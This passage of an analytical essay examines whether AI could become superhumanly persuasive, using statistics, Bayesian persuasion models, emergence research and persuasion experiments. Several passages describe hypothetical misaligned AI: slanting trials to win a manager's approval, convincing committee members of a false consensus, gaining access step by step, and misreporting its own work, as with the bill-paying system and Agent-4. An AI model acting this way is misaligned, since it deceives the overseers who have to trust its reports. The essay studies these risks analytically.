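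3. The size of the population determines how far out the best person is. There are enough people in the world to expect one runner about six standard deviations above average, and that runner is Bolt.
4. Population size has nothing to do with what nature permits, so it would be a "crazy coincidence" if the human record were also the natural limit.

Alexander's third step is to consider what we would see if nature did limit human runners. If nobody could run faster than 15 miles per hour, many athletes would run at almost exactly that speed and none would stand out. A limit on charisma would have the same effect. In a normal distribution, about 2,300 of the world's 8 billion people are more than five standard deviations above average, and about eight are more than six. With a hard limit at five, those 2,300 people would all tie for the most charismatic person alive.

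We know from race times that runners don't bunch up like this, but we have no similar measure for politicians. Clinton's victories also depended on his party, his opponents and the economy, and most people with his gifts never run for office. We probably wouldn't know if 2,300 others could have done as well in his place.

The first step is easier to accept. Alexander finds it odd to imagine an AI that can invent starships but can't handle a social situation. Still, even if an AI could learn social skills, it may not learn them soon, because it needs people to practise on.

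### The best of eight billion

Statisticians have a formula for how far out the largest of *n* random draws from a normal distribution usually lies. In the version that Ma and Tian (2025) use, measured in standard deviations (SD) above the average, it is:

typical best = √(2 ln *n*) − (ln ln *n* + ln 4π) ÷ (2√(2 ln *n*))

For 8 billion people, ln *n* is 22.8. The first term is then 6.75 and the second is 0.42, which leaves 6.33.

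| Number of people | Typical best |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3.1 SD |
| 1 million | 4.8 SD |
| 8 billion | 6.3 SD |
| 8 trillion | 7.3 SD |

The online guide *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* gives a similar result by a different method, with the largest of 10 billion draws averaging about 6.45.

Alexander's "+6 SD" is therefore about right. But a population a thousand times larger would add only one standard deviation, so the human record depends only weakly on population size. This doesn't weaken the argument, because an AI is not another draw from the human population, just as a motorcycle can be faster than Bolt without being the best of 8 trillion runners.

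We can't tell from the calculation how much more persuasive each further standard deviation would make someone. Standard deviations of running speed convert into metres per second, but nobody has a comparable unit for charisma in general. In text experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues put the spread between human persuaders of the same class at about 0.7 percentage points, so one more standard deviation would hardly matter there. Yet the AI in those experiments was 4 points better than the best human. The human persuaders had similar results because none of them could type 300 words in a second, a limit that doesn't apply to a machine.

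The comparison with running also fails because persuasion has a much closer upper limit. Alexander notes that light travels millions of times faster than Bolt at his best, but a persuader can't do better than win over every listener. In the same experiments, 48% of the people who opposed a policy supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% for different groups of human persuaders, so even a perfect persuader could only about double the AI's figure.

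Charisma may not follow a bell curve. According to *Forecasting extreme outcomes*, a post on predicting records, data that fit a normal distribution well for typical values can depart from it at the extremes. Human height fits only up to two or three standard deviations from the average, and the tallest people are much taller than the curve predicts. Robert Wadlow, the tallest man on record, was 2.72 metres tall, well over ten standard deviations above average, because of a pituitary disorder. If charisma has outliers like this, the best humans are more than 6.3 standard deviations above average. But Wadlow also shows that something with an unusual cause can go far beyond the ordinary range, so an AI, which would certainly be unusual, might do the same.

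Alexander presents the conclusion as a weak prediction. He ranks persuaders from an ordinary person to the coolest kid in a group of school friends, then a very good salesman, then Steve Jobs, and suggests that a superhuman persuader might be only one, two or three steps beyond Jobs.

### Many persuaders in one

Alexander also argues that an AI could be superhuman without beating any human at that person's own style. His examples of great persuaders include Clinton, the strategist Dominic Cummings, the statesman Otto von Bismarck, Jobs and Taylor Swift, who succeed in very different ways and with different people. An AI might be able to match all five, which no person could do.

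How much this would help depends on whether they persuade the same people. Suppose each of the five can win over 20% of listeners. If being open to one has nothing to do with being open to another, the share that at least one of them can win over is:

1 − 0.8⁵ = 67%

But if the same credulous fifth of the population falls for all five, an AI that combines them still wins over only 20%.

The experiments suggest a lot of overlap. In their *Science* study, Hackenburg and colleagues found that tailoring arguments to the listener added less than half a percentage point. However, their reward model could only choose among replies written in one style, so the study didn't test whether some listeners would have preferred another. In the 2026 study, the human persuaders reported that in 71% of their conversations they relied more on stories, values or open questions than on facts. On average, these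 conversations were about as persuasive as the fact-led ones. That could mean style makes no difference, or that each style works on different people.

An AI with many personalities would also face practical problems. It has to find out which personality suits a listener before the listener loses patience, and someone who notices it switch may stop trusting it. It could also be exposed if a manager who knows it as a blunt accountant talks to an auditor who knows it as a warm confidant. A politician who gives different speeches to different audiences runs the same risk, but private chats are harder to compare than speeches.

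Alexander expects that even people who distrust charm would find a persuader who suits them. They might admire a writer for thinking clearly, and an AI could write like that too. The AI wouldn't necessarily need to manipulate them, since a clear writer may persuade people by being right.

### Evolution

Skill at persuading others has probably always affected our chances of having children, while skill at mathematics hardly has. Sceptics infer that evolution has made humans very good persuaders, so machines should surpass us in mathematics long before they surpass us in persuasion. Evolution should also have made people hard to manipulate, as Barnes argued in 2021.

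Evolution favored persuasive people, but that doesn't show that the best human persuaders mark the limit. It also favored fast runners, and horses are still faster. Human persuaders are limited by a brain that has to fit through the birth canal, gets tired and can hold only one conversation at a time. Our ancestors also only had to be more persuasive than their rivals, who had the same limits.

Our defences against persuasion may work better against humans than against machines. When a person writes us a long and thoughtful reply, the effort is some evidence that they care about us. A language model can produce the same reply with almost no effort, so the reply's length is no longer much evidence of care. Evolution also could not have made people impossible to persuade, because someone who rejects all advice misses the good advice too.

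The objection that the best human persuaders mark the limit is more convincing for conversations in person. People evolved to read faces and voices and to deal with others they knew, not to type to strangers. So AI's victories in text-based persuasion are weak evidence that it could outdo Clinton in a room full of voters. Alexander imagines an AI trying to outdo him by video call, using an extremely attractive avatar.

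### Luck and noise

Intelligence helps only where there is enough skill to acquire. Two competent players always draw at noughts and crosses, however clever they are. Chess rewards skill much more, but unlike politics it has fixed rules, clear results and little luck. Sceptics suspect that many supposed political geniuses were the right people at the right time, since few rose to power more than once or in more than one kind of society. They also argue that a competent salesperson gains more from finding the right customers and making many attempts than from extra talent.

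Luck affects whether any one conversation succeeds, so it takes many to show which approach works better. Suppose one way of opening a conversation succeeds 52% of the time and another 50%. A persuader would need to try each about 10,000 times to have a good chance of detecting the difference. The canvassers in the 2026 study had each held about 10,000 conversations in their careers, half the number needed. A company whose chatbot talks to millions of people could detect the difference in a day, if it could measure the results.

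This helps an AI that makes the same kind of request repeatedly, but it helps much less with a one-off decision, such as whether a president signs a treaty, because there are few similar cases to learn from. If social life is too noisy for anyone to become highly skilled at persuasion, the best evidence will come from one-off decisions.

### Adaptation and stubborn minds

Unlike a computer with a security flaw, which stays vulnerable until someone repairs it, people who notice someone exploiting them warn each other, change the rules or support a rival. A persuasive technique may therefore lose its power as it spreads, and an AI that seeks influence would soon face organised opposition.

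People can adapt to AI persuasion only if they notice it. Hackenburg and colleagues considered whether people might learn to dismiss arguments they recognise as AI-generated, but reported that labelling messages as AI-generated has not been found to make them less persuasive. They think limited access is another likely barrier to AI persuasion, because platforms may demand more proof of identity as AI improves, which might keep a persuasive system from ever reaching its intended audience. Adaptation also takes time. A society may learn from its mistakes over ten years, but that is too slow to help a manager who has to decide on a plan this week.

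The limit might also lie in the listener's mind. In their earlier study, Hackenburg and colleagues noted that influential theories of communication imply "hard psychological limits" to how far people can be persuaded. If so, each improvement in a persuader's skill would add less than the last. But we can't tell from the theories where the limits are, and persuasive effects did not clearly level off in the researchers' own data on larger models.

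The limits probably also differ between people and situations, and *AI Persuasion as a Threat to Human Control* (2026) lists several factors that could matter. Experts and people with firm views may be harder to influence, so a junior laboratory employee might be easier to persuade than a senior one, though persuading the senior one could have much larger consequences. People can pay closer attention when more is at stake, but only if they realise this. They pay less attention when they trust the source or cannot check everything themselves. A limit on how far a stranger can shift someone's views in 14 minutes may therefore be a poor guide to how far an adviser could shift them after a year of trust.

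### Finding deals that suit everyone

All of these objections treat persuasion as a contest between a persuader and someone who resists. Binder (2026), in *Persuasion as Market Making*, starts from cases where people have no reason to resist. The easiest way to persuade people to do something is to show them that it is in their interest, which is easiest when it is true. An AI that was superhumanly good at finding such opportunities would be superhumanly persuasive without deceiving anyone. Binder therefore regards rational persuasion as a lower bound on how persuasive AI could be, and manipulation could only add to it.

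An intermediary who knows what many people want can find far more deals than two people can on their own, because any two people may have little to offer each other. Suppose Ann wants Ben's job, Ben wants Carla's and Carla wants Ann's. No two of them would agree to swap, but all three would accept a three-way exchange. Among 100 people there are 4,950 possible pairs and 323,400 possible three-way exchanges, too many for any person to consider. Financial market makers earn money in a similar way, by trading with buyers and sellers who would otherwise have to find each other.

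Binder's main example is Lyndon Johnson, who became leader of the Democrats in the US Senate in the 1950s. The position had almost no formal power, and the two previous leaders had both lost their Senate seats. Johnson treated all 203 committee seats as possible trades and persuaded senators to exchange them, so that more senators got the committees they wanted. He also traded votes, campaign money and help with local projects. Many senators disliked and distrusted him, but they needed what he could arrange. His success in a job that had gone badly for his predecessors is some evidence against the view that political success is mostly luck.

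These deals can leave everyone worse off even though each person gains by accepting. Suppose 100 managers could each gain £10,000 a year by giving an AI more access to their departments. Each grant of access also makes the AI more powerful, which costs every manager £300. Accepting leaves a manager £9,700 better off than refusing, whatever the others do. But if all of them accept, each gains £10,000 and loses £30,000.

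Competition between AI systems could reduce what each one can demand in return for its help. People might also use their own AI to compare offers. But Binder doubts that the competition would stay balanced, because a system that finds better deals gains money and information that help it find more.

The argument proves less about persuasion than its name suggests. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) distinguishes between getting someone to act by changing their incentives and by changing their beliefs. Johnson often changed incentives. A senator who gave up a seat for a better one received something of value, and the only persuasion was in explaining the offer. If arranging such trades also counts as influence, an AI could well be better at it than any human. How much better depends on how many good deals people have missed, which nobody knows.

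People also have to believe that a deal is good, and an AI's record of good advice gives them a reason to believe it. The forum post *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* predicts that trusting the AI will be in people's interest, and that the main question will be whether they notice when something is wrong. It rejects the comparison to a salesman working on a reluctant customer. If an assistant's last 99 recommendations were sound, a person can reasonably accept the hundredth without much checking, even though that one may serve the assistant's interests instead of theirs.

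### A judge who cannot be fooled

Kamenica and Gentzkow asked how much a persuader can achieve with a listener who is perfectly rational and knows exactly what the persuader is doing. In their example, a prosecutor wants a judge to convict as often as possible. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The judge considers wrongful convictions and wrongful acquittals equally bad, so she convicts if guilt is at least 50% likely.

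Without any evidence she acquits everyone. If the prosecutor runs an investigation that always reveals the truth, she convicts the guilty 30%. The prosecutor can do better with a less accurate investigation, one that always reports "guilty" for guilty defendants but also does so for three innocent defendants in seven. For 100 defendants, the results are:

| | Report says guilty | Report says innocent |
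|---|---|---|
| 30 guilty defendants | 30 | 0 |
| 70 innocent defendants | 30 | 40 |

After a "guilty" report, the probability of guilt is 30 ÷ 60 = 50%, so the judge convicts. She convicts 60 people although she knows only 30 are guilty. The prosecutor has not lied, and the judge knows how he designed the investigation and why.

The judge is no worse off than if she had ignored the prosecutor. If she acquitted everyone, she would be right in 70 cases out of 100. With his evidence, she is also right in 70, correctly convicting 30 people and correctly acquitting 40. The prosecutor gets all the benefit of the investigation, and the other 30 people are convicted although they are innocent.

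No prosecutor could get more than 60 convictions from this judge, however intelligent. A rational listener's beliefs can go up or down with each report, but on average they must equal what she believed at the start. Here she ends up certain of innocence 40% of the time and 50% sure of guilt the other 60%:

0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3

To get the most convictions, the prosecutor should raise the judge's belief in guilt just enough for her to convict, and no further. The highest possible conviction rate is therefore her starting belief divided by the belief she requires, or 0.3 ÷ 0.5 = 60%. If she required 90% certainty, the highest rate would be 33%, barely more than the 30% he would get by revealing the truth.

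A superintelligence therefore has no advantage with this listener over a competent lawyer who can do the arithmetic, because the listener's initial belief and standard of proof set the limit. In another of Kamenica and Gentzkow's examples, a car dealer gains by admitting that a car doesn't suit certain buyers, because the admission makes the remaining buyers more willing to pay. An AI could similarly win approval for doubtful plans by admitting which of its plans are hopeless.

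The same thing could happen to the manager from the earlier example. If 30% of the AI's proposals are good and the manager approves any that seem at least 50% likely to be good, an AI that designs the trials can get 60% of its proposals approved, half of them bad. This works because the manager can only approve or reject. Suppose instead that the AI wants to pay bills of up to £1,000 without a signature, and the manager sets the limit at £1,000 multiplied by the probability that the plan is good. If that probability starts at 30%, the limit would average £300 however the AI designed the trial, so slanting the trial would not help it.

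### What the model assumes

The prosecutor has to choose the investigation before knowing what it will find, and then report the findings truthfully. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that their conclusions still hold if he can withhold information, as long as the judge can verify what he does report and knows what kind of investigation he ran. They also prove that a persuader in their model gains at least as much as in any other form of communication with the same rational listener, so the model gives an upper bound on the persuader's gain even when he can't commit in this way.

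Outright faking makes persuasion harder. In *Persuasion via Weak Institutions*, a firm reads a central bank's report before investing, without knowing whether the country's leader dictated it. Suppose the prosecutor similarly replaces some reports with fakes that always say "guilty", and the judge can't tell which are fake. She will convict as long as no more than 30 of the 70 innocent defendants get a "guilty" report. He can fake up to three reports in seven and still get 60 convictions, if he makes the real investigations more accurate to compensate. If he fakes any more, she ignores every report and convicts nobody.

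The persuader must also know the listener. In *Data-Driven Persuasion* (2025), the prosecutor is inexperienced and knows only that the court convicts 40% of defendants. Suppose the judge convicts when she thinks guilt is at least 50% likely. The share of defendants who are guilty could be as low as 20%, if half of those convicted are guilty and everyone acquitted is innocent. It could also be nearly 70%, if everyone convicted is guilty and so are almost half of those acquitted. An investigation designed for one case may fail in the other. Robertson studies a judge who dreads wrongful convictions more than she values correct verdicts. The prosecutor can still gain, even if her dread is extreme, but only if he doesn't underestimate it. If he persuades her that guilt is 50% likely when she requires 60%, she acquits everyone.

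The judge is vulnerable because she has no other evidence. Whenever she convicts, guilt and innocence are equally likely, so even a little extra information would help her, as Kamenica and Gentzkow note. Suppose she asks a colleague whose independent opinion is right only 60% of the time, and she convicts only if the colleague also thinks the defendant is guilty. Convictions fall from 60 to 30 in every 100 cases, with 18 of them correct, and she is right in 76 cases instead of 70. If the prosecutor expects this, his best response is a more accurate investigation that produces 50 convictions, 30 of them correct. She is then right in 80 cases.

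Real listeners are not perfectly rational, so the upper bound doesn't protect them. They forget who designed a study, overlook what it left out and, in the 2026 experiments, could hardly tell true claims from false ones. Kamenica and Gentzkow suggest that if persuasion systematically harms the people it is aimed at, limited rationality may be the reason. An AI's advantage over the best humans would then come largely from the difference between how people judge evidence and how a perfectly rational listener would.

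## Would the ability grow gradually or jump?

A "jump" in AI persuasion could mean a sudden change in a system's skill, in its score on a test, or in its effects on the world. These don't have to happen together. A system that improves slightly every month may fail a pass-or-fail test for a year and then pass it. A slightly better advocate can also get a committee to usually approve a proposal it used to usually reject.

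### Gradual growth can still be fast

So far, persuasive skill has grown fairly steadily with model size. In the study of 19 models, each tenfold increase in training computation added about the same amount of persuasiveness. From this trend, Hackenburg and colleagues calculated that a model trained with 100 times the computation of the most advanced models of 2025 would be only 3.19 percentage points more persuasive. Human skill also has no obvious gaps, from random laypeople through tournament winners to elite debaters.

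But the human range is narrow. Only 3.6 points separated laypeople from debaters in the 2026 experiments, and seven months of changes to post-training raised GPT-4o's effect by 3.5 points. The two studies used different issues and participants, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that a single update could move a model through most of the human range. Someone who tested AI once a year might find it no more persuasive than an ordinary person one year and more persuasive than champion debaters the next. Results changed in roughly this way between the studies that Hölbling and colleagues pooled in 2025, which found a tie between AI and people, and the 2026 experiments.

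### How scoring can make progress look sudden

Since 2022, researchers have argued about whether language models acquire abilities suddenly as they get larger. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025), a survey of the debate, gives an early example from three-digit addition. A model with 6 billion parameters got 1% of the sums right, one with 13 billion got 8%, and one with 175 billion got 80%.

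Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, attributed most such jumps to the marking. A model writes its answer in small pieces called tokens, and many tests give a mark only if every token is right. If each token is right with probability *p*, independently of the others, then the chance that an answer of *L* tokens earns the mark is:

chance of a correct answer = *p*ᴸ

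For an answer of five tokens, this gives:

| Each token right | Whole answer right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 3% |
| 70% | 17% |
| 90% | 59% |
| 98% | 90% |

When a test gives credit only for fully correct answers, a model that improves steadily on each token seems to learn nothing for a long time and then almost everything at once. When Schaeffer and colleagues rescored GPT-3's arithmetic answers by counting wrong tokens, the progress looked smooth. They also asked more questions and found that small models, which had seemed to score zero, did slightly better than chance. On BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, more than 92% of the claimed jumps appeared under two scoring rules, neither of which gave credit for a near miss.

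Later work has shown that some jumps are real. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du et al., 2024) used scores that give partial credit, such as the probability a model assigns to the right answer, and still found sudden improvement once the model's general error at predicting text fell below a certain level. Berti and colleagues add that counting wrong tokens is a poor measure of arithmetic. A model that adds 4,237 and 5,487 and gets 2,724 instead of 9,724 has only one digit wrong but is off by 7,000.

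Chance in training also affects whether an ability seems to jump. Developers start each training run from random numbers. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained the same small models many times to see how much this matters. On some tasks, the runs split into clear successes and clear failures, with few in between, and the success rate rose smoothly with model size. But a developer who trains only one model of each size would see a sudden jump from failure to success.

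In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied how abilities appear during individual training runs. Their models learned to continue a repeated sequence of numbers within a short stretch of training. The timing of this jump varied from run to run, and it came earlier in larger models. The jump coincided with a change in which earlier parts of the input the model drew on. When the researchers copied the new pattern into a version of the model from just before the jump, that version gained most of the ability. Their largest model had only 410 million adjustable numbers, so modern chatbots may not learn in the same way.

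Persuasion draws on many skills, including recalling facts, following an argument and guessing what the listener thinks. If each skill appeared suddenly but at a different time, overall persuasive ability would probably still rise fairly smoothly. An analysis by Sun and Wang, described by Berti and colleagues, supports this. It covered several thousand language models and found no sharp transition on any of twelve general tests.

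The usual measure of persuasion is an average, which gives credit for small movements and is unlikely to create a false jump. Other measures can, such as the count of people crossing the midpoint that Akbulut and colleagues used. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives a general form for such measures, the probability that an underlying score *Z* exceeds a threshold *τ*:

share who pass = P(*Z* > *τ*)

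Suppose people's ratings follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points, and anyone above 50 says yes. If the average rating is 30, about 2% of people say yes. That share rises to 16% at an average of 40, 50% at 50, and 84% at 60. The first ten-point rise in the average adds 14 percentage points, and each of the next two adds 34.

If the standard deviation is 30 points instead, the four figures are 25%, 37%, 50% and 63%, and the jump nearly disappears. The public's opinions vary widely, so an AI would win people over gradually as it became more persuasive. A board of directors whose members have similar backgrounds and views might change its mind almost all at once.

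### A committee of nine

Schaeffer and colleagues recommend a finer score, which shows how a skill is growing. It doesn't help with decisions that really are pass or fail, such as a committee's vote on a plan, because a member who moved from strong opposition to mild doubt still votes no.

Suppose a nine-member committee needs five votes to approve a plan, and each member agrees with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance of approval is the sum of the chances of getting exactly five, six, seven, eight or nine votes:

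chance of approval = Σ C(9, *k*) × *p*ᵏ × (1 − *p*)⁹⁻ᵏ, for *k* from 5 to 9

C(9, *k*) is the number of different groups of *k* members who could vote yes, which is 126 for five votes. The results are:

| Each member agrees | Committee approves |
|---|---|
| 20% | 2% |
| 30% | 10% |
| 40% | 27% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 73% |
| 70% | 90% |
| 80% | 98% |

Suppose a committee of nine members needs five votes to approve a plan, and each member decides independently. An advocate who raises each member's chance of agreeing from 40% to 60% raises the chance of approval from 27% to 73%. In an assembly of 99 members that needs 50 votes, the same improvement would raise it from about 2% to about 98%.

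In the 2026 experiments, different groups of human persuaders won over 24% to 34% of the people who had opposed a policy, and AI won over 48%. At those rates, a human advocate facing a committee of nine opponents would win the vote between 4% and 16% of the time, and the AI would win 45% of the time. Real committee members would be better informed than survey participants and would have more to lose, so these figures are only an illustration.

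The calculation assumes that committee members vote independently, which they rarely do. They read the same proposal, discuss it and often defer to the same colleague. If all nine always voted the same way, the committee would behave like one person, and its chance of approving would rise only from 40% to 60%. If they followed the chair half of the time and voted independently otherwise, the chance would rise from 33% to 67%. An AI that makes the same argument to all nine also makes their votes less independent, because a member who spots a flaw in it can point it out to everyone.

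The change can also be more sudden if committee members watch each other. If undecided members join whichever side they expect to win, one or two early supporters may bring in the rest. Linch counts changing what people think others believe or will do as a form of persuasion, such as convincing generals that all the other generals support a coup. The belief becomes true because each general acts on it. An AI that convinced each committee member that the other eight were in favour might not need to convince anyone that the plan was good.

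A stricter voting rule delays the sudden change but doesn't remove it. If approval must be unanimous, the chance is *p*⁹, the same formula as for a nine-token answer. Raising *p* from 40% to 60% then barely helps, since approval is still only 1% likely. Approval becomes more likely than not only when each member is at least 93% likely to agree.

### Training on persuasion itself

A jump in the skill itself would need a new cause, most plausibly much more intensive training on whether persuasion succeeds. Developers can train a model on mathematics by letting it attempt a problem thousands of times while a computer immediately checks each answer. Tadepalli contrasts such "checkable" tasks with "fuzzy" ones, which are hard to evaluate, and persuasion is fuzzy.

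Feedback from people is slow and expensive. The reward model in the *Science* study was trained on 56,283 conversations. At the study's average of nine minutes each, they took about 8,400 hours. Finding out whether a change of mind lasts takes months longer. Each conversation also produces only one result, which isn't enough to identify which of the model's replies helped and which did harm.

Changes in opinion are the easiest result to collect, but training a model to produce them might not make it better at winning consent for a plan. In the petition experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, what changed people's opinions did not predict what they did.

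Simulated listeners could remove most of these delays. In *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion*, Liu, Shen and colleagues (2026) name realistic simulation and frequent feedback as the two obstacles to training models for long persuasive conversations. They built a simulated listener whose opinion can go down as well as up. After each turn, their system asks the listener three questions and infers its state of mind from the probabilities it gives to possible answers. The system then rewards the persuader for each turn instead of only at the end. Researchers could not question a person this often, because the questions would interrupt the conversation and might change the person's mind.

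This kind of training does work on other models. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025) describes training a 3-billion-parameter model to persuade an 8-billion-parameter one. The smaller model became comparably persuasive to some larger models, though less so than the most advanced ones, and much of the gain carried over to two listeners not used in training. All of the listeners were language models, which learn from much of the same text, so the persuader may have learned what convinces models rather than people.

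A better simulation might fix this. *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026) describes training a model to update its beliefs as a particular kind of decision-maker would. The reward is 1 minus the gap between the model's belief and the decision-maker's, so a model that answers 70% when the decision-maker would believe 60% gets 0.9. But the decision-maker's beliefs come from equations about how people think, so the simulated listener can only be as realistic as those equations are.

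If someone built a simulated listener that reliably predicted how real people respond, persuasion would be nearly as easy to check as mathematics, and AI persuasive ability could rise very quickly. Nobody has shown that simulated listeners are this good. The tests that Dementaviciute and colleagues compared, many of which use simulated listeners, rank models very differently. Companies with popular chatbots can instead track whether users come back, buy something or take advice across millions of real conversations, without paying anyone to take part.

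### Voices, relationships and crowds

AI could be more persuasive with voice and video than with text alone. *Whale You Go Green?* (Poonsiriwong and Pataranutaporn, 2026) randomly assigned 576 Americans to talk with one of four voiced avatars, message a text chatbot, or have no conversation. The avatars were a beluga whale, likenesses of Greta Thunberg and Emma Watson, and an ordinary woman. Participants then chose between products in an imaginary shop. All four avatars led people to choose more sustainable products than the text chatbot did, with no clear difference between the avatars.

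The text chatbot had hardly any effect, since the avatars' lead over it was almost exactly as large as their lead over having no conversation. This is surprising given the results of Hackenburg and colleagues, but the researchers had told all of the AI systems to give figures mostly when asked, which limited the text chatbot's main strength. Unlike the chatbot, the avatars had a face, a voice and a spoken conversation, and we don't know which of these mattered.

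Two months later, only the whale's group still chose more sustainably than people who had no conversation, and half of the participants had not returned. Other research on avatars is mixed. Poonsiriwong and Pataranutaporn cite one study in which an avatar did not reliably lead people to choose healthier snacks, and another in which text, voice and avatar versions of the same system had similar effects. Avatars might produce a one-time jump in persuasiveness when they come into wide use, but the evidence for even that is weak.

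There is less evidence about long relationships. *Talk2AI* (2026) collected more than 30,000 conversation turns from people who discussed the same subject with the same model over four weeks. Researchers can use the data to study how persuasion develops, but the data alone don't show that it grows. *Memory-Driven Self-Disclosure and Relational Turning Points* (2026) covers ten daily voice conversations with 24 students and measures closeness and enjoyment, not persuasion.

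A person's trust in an assistant should grow gradually, however fast the assistant's skill grows, because trust depends on experience. But a company can replace the model behind an assistant overnight. The new model would inherit the user's trust and the old model's memories of the user, so even a modest increase in skill could have a large effect immediately.

Many AI systems working together might also persuade people whom a single system could not. In *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (2025), participants watched an AI argue for different eating habits while a second AI listened. When the second AI gave in after some friendly small talk, participants changed their attitudes by 0.625 points more than when it held out. People seem to follow a crowd even when its members are AIs.

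But compared with having no second AI, one that gave in did not make people significantly more persuaded, while one that held out made them significantly less persuaded. The experiment is therefore better evidence that a single dissenting AI protects people than that agreement among AIs persuades them. It involved only two AI systems, and nobody seems to have tested the effect of hundreds.

### Faster AI research

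The best-documented possible cause of a jump is AI's growing role in improving AI. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* reports that by August 2026, AI systems completed 26% of Anthropic's internal research and development work with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months earlier. The organisation METR found that capabilities at Anthropic had improved about twice as fast in 2026 as over the previous year and a half, mostly because AI helped with research. But METR's estimate concerns well-specified tasks, and nobody has measured a similar acceleration in persuasion.

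If AI progress doubled in speed, persuasive ability would grow faster but still gradually. An improvement like GPT-4o's 3.5 points would take three and a half months instead of seven. A jump would require something closer to an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems build better successors and compress years of progress into months or less.

Persuasion might lag behind even then. Linch (2026) explains in *AI is already massively speeding up AI research* that AI speeds up only the research work and does not by itself provide more computing power or data. Similarly, Linch says, the physicists at Los Alamos would not have built the atomic bomb in half the time by thinking twice as fast. This limit applies even more strongly to persuasion, because the data come from people, who take as long as ever to hold a conversation and change their minds.

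Even if the ability grew gradually, the public could see a sudden jump. Scott Alexander, in his Astral Codex Ten essay, expects that companies in the middle of an intelligence explosion would release few new models, because they would rather use their resources to go faster. The next system the public saw might then be several generations ahead of the last. The company's staff would have used each generation in turn, and would also have been the first people it could persuade.

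### Was Altman right?

Sam Altman predicted in October 2023 that AI would be capable of superhuman persuasion "well before it is superhuman at general intelligence". The Decoder's *OpenAI's Sam Altman warned of AI's "superhuman persuasion" in 2023* (2025) said that 2025 had proved him right, and warned about chatbots that make a business of "understanding" people. That conclusion was premature. Chatbots had clearly strongly influenced some of their users, but that doesn't require more skill than the best humans have, and the pooled evidence at the time still showed chatbots to be about as persuasive as ordinary people.

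By mid-2026, a narrow version of the prediction had come true, because AI systems beat the experts in the text conversations that Hackenburg and colleagues studied and were not yet superhuman in general. The prediction had not come true by Linch's stricter standard, which covers far more than text conversations. Linch thinks most researchers who run persuasion experiments would rate current systems more highly, because they give more weight to laboratory results.

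The prediction is also hard to prove wrong. An AI that surpassed people at everything would surpass them at persuasion too, so superhuman persuasion could not come later than superhuman ability in general. The prediction could only be wrong about persuasion coming "well before", and Altman did not define that phrase.

It is more informative to compare persuasion with particular AI abilities, and persuasion does not seem to be ahead of them. Linch observes that people in persuasion-heavy industries use language models about as much as other office workers do, while software engineers use them far more. If AI were as good at sales as it is at programming, we would expect salespeople to have adopted it as quickly as programmers did. Part of this gap could exist because some industries can adopt new tools more easily than others.

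Planning seems to have come before persuasion as well. In 2021, Barnes gave a 15% chance that highly competent persuasion would arrive at least a year before long-horizon planning. By September 2026, according to GovAI, OpenAI's systems were routinely completing research tasks that would take its staff days. No experiment has shown an AI meeting Barnes's standard for persuasion, which includes keeping people's trust for days.

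*Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion* argues that superhuman persuasion is reasonably likely in the near future, but Linch wrote most of it before METR published its findings. In a note added at the top in December 2026, Linch now considers it "somewhat less likely" that superhuman persuasion will be developed or deployed before AI research is fully automated, and leans towards giving a pause in AI development higher priority. Linch still thinks much of the article is broadly right.

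The note cites evidence that AI research is speeding up, but none that persuasion has stalled. If automated research comes first, superhuman persuasion may be one of several new abilities that arrive within a short period. People would then have little time to get used to AI systems that are only slightly better than the best human persuaders.

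## How could an AI win approval for its own plans?

An AI with aims of its own might not need to seize anything. People could give it money, factories or authority because it had convinced them that this was wise, and then find that they could not take these back. The argument that this could happen has five premises:

1. The AI has an objective that its developers and users did not intend.
2. It needs human consent or cooperation to advance that objective.
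3. It has access to the people who decide.
4. It can move them to agree.
5. The step they agree to is hard to reverse.

All five premises have to be true. If each were 80% likely given the ones before it, the chance of all five would be 0.8⁵, or about 33%. If each were 50% likely, it would be about 3%. Nobody has measured these probabilities, but moderate doubt about each premise leads to strong doubt about the conclusion. But the calculation covers only one request by one AI, and an AI that works in thousands of offices makes many requests.

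An AI that could build its own factories without anyone's consent would be more dangerous than one that needed consent, so it isn't always good news if a premise is false.

### Would an AI have its own objective?

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic considered "decision sabotage" in governments, in which a model shapes the information that reaches important officials to get decisions that suit it. Anthropic judged the risk small for its model Claude Opus 4.6, mainly because its tests had found no coherent goals that would lead the model to do this. To influence a government, a model would have to make many choices about what to show to whom, over many conversations. If its inclinations changed from one setting to the next, it would push officials in different directions, and the effects would mostly cancel out.

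Anthropic could not completely rule out that an adversary had planted a hidden behaviour in the model, because it sees little of how governments use its systems. It also warned that its findings might not apply to later models. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's second such report, Anthropic has since raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low".

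In *AI 2027*, the unintended objective comes from training. A fictional company, OpenBrain, trains its system Agent-4 mostly to succeed at difficult tasks. A small share of the training is for honesty, and outside a few areas the company can't tell honest claims from ones that only look honest. Agent-4 ends up caring about finishing tasks and advancing AI research, and treats its other instructions much as a profit-seeking chief executive treats regulations. *AI 2027* presents this as one hypothesis and says that researchers disagree about what goals such systems would have.

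The argument may also hold with a weaker first premise. Linch counts it as persuasion when a model presents facts selectively out of habits it learned in training, even if it never plans to. For example, if training rewarded the bill-paying system for finishing tasks quickly, it might always describe unsupervised work a little too favourably, without anyone having decided to mislead the manager. Unlike an inclination that changes from day to day, this bias would be the same in every office that used the system.

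### The story in *AI 2027*

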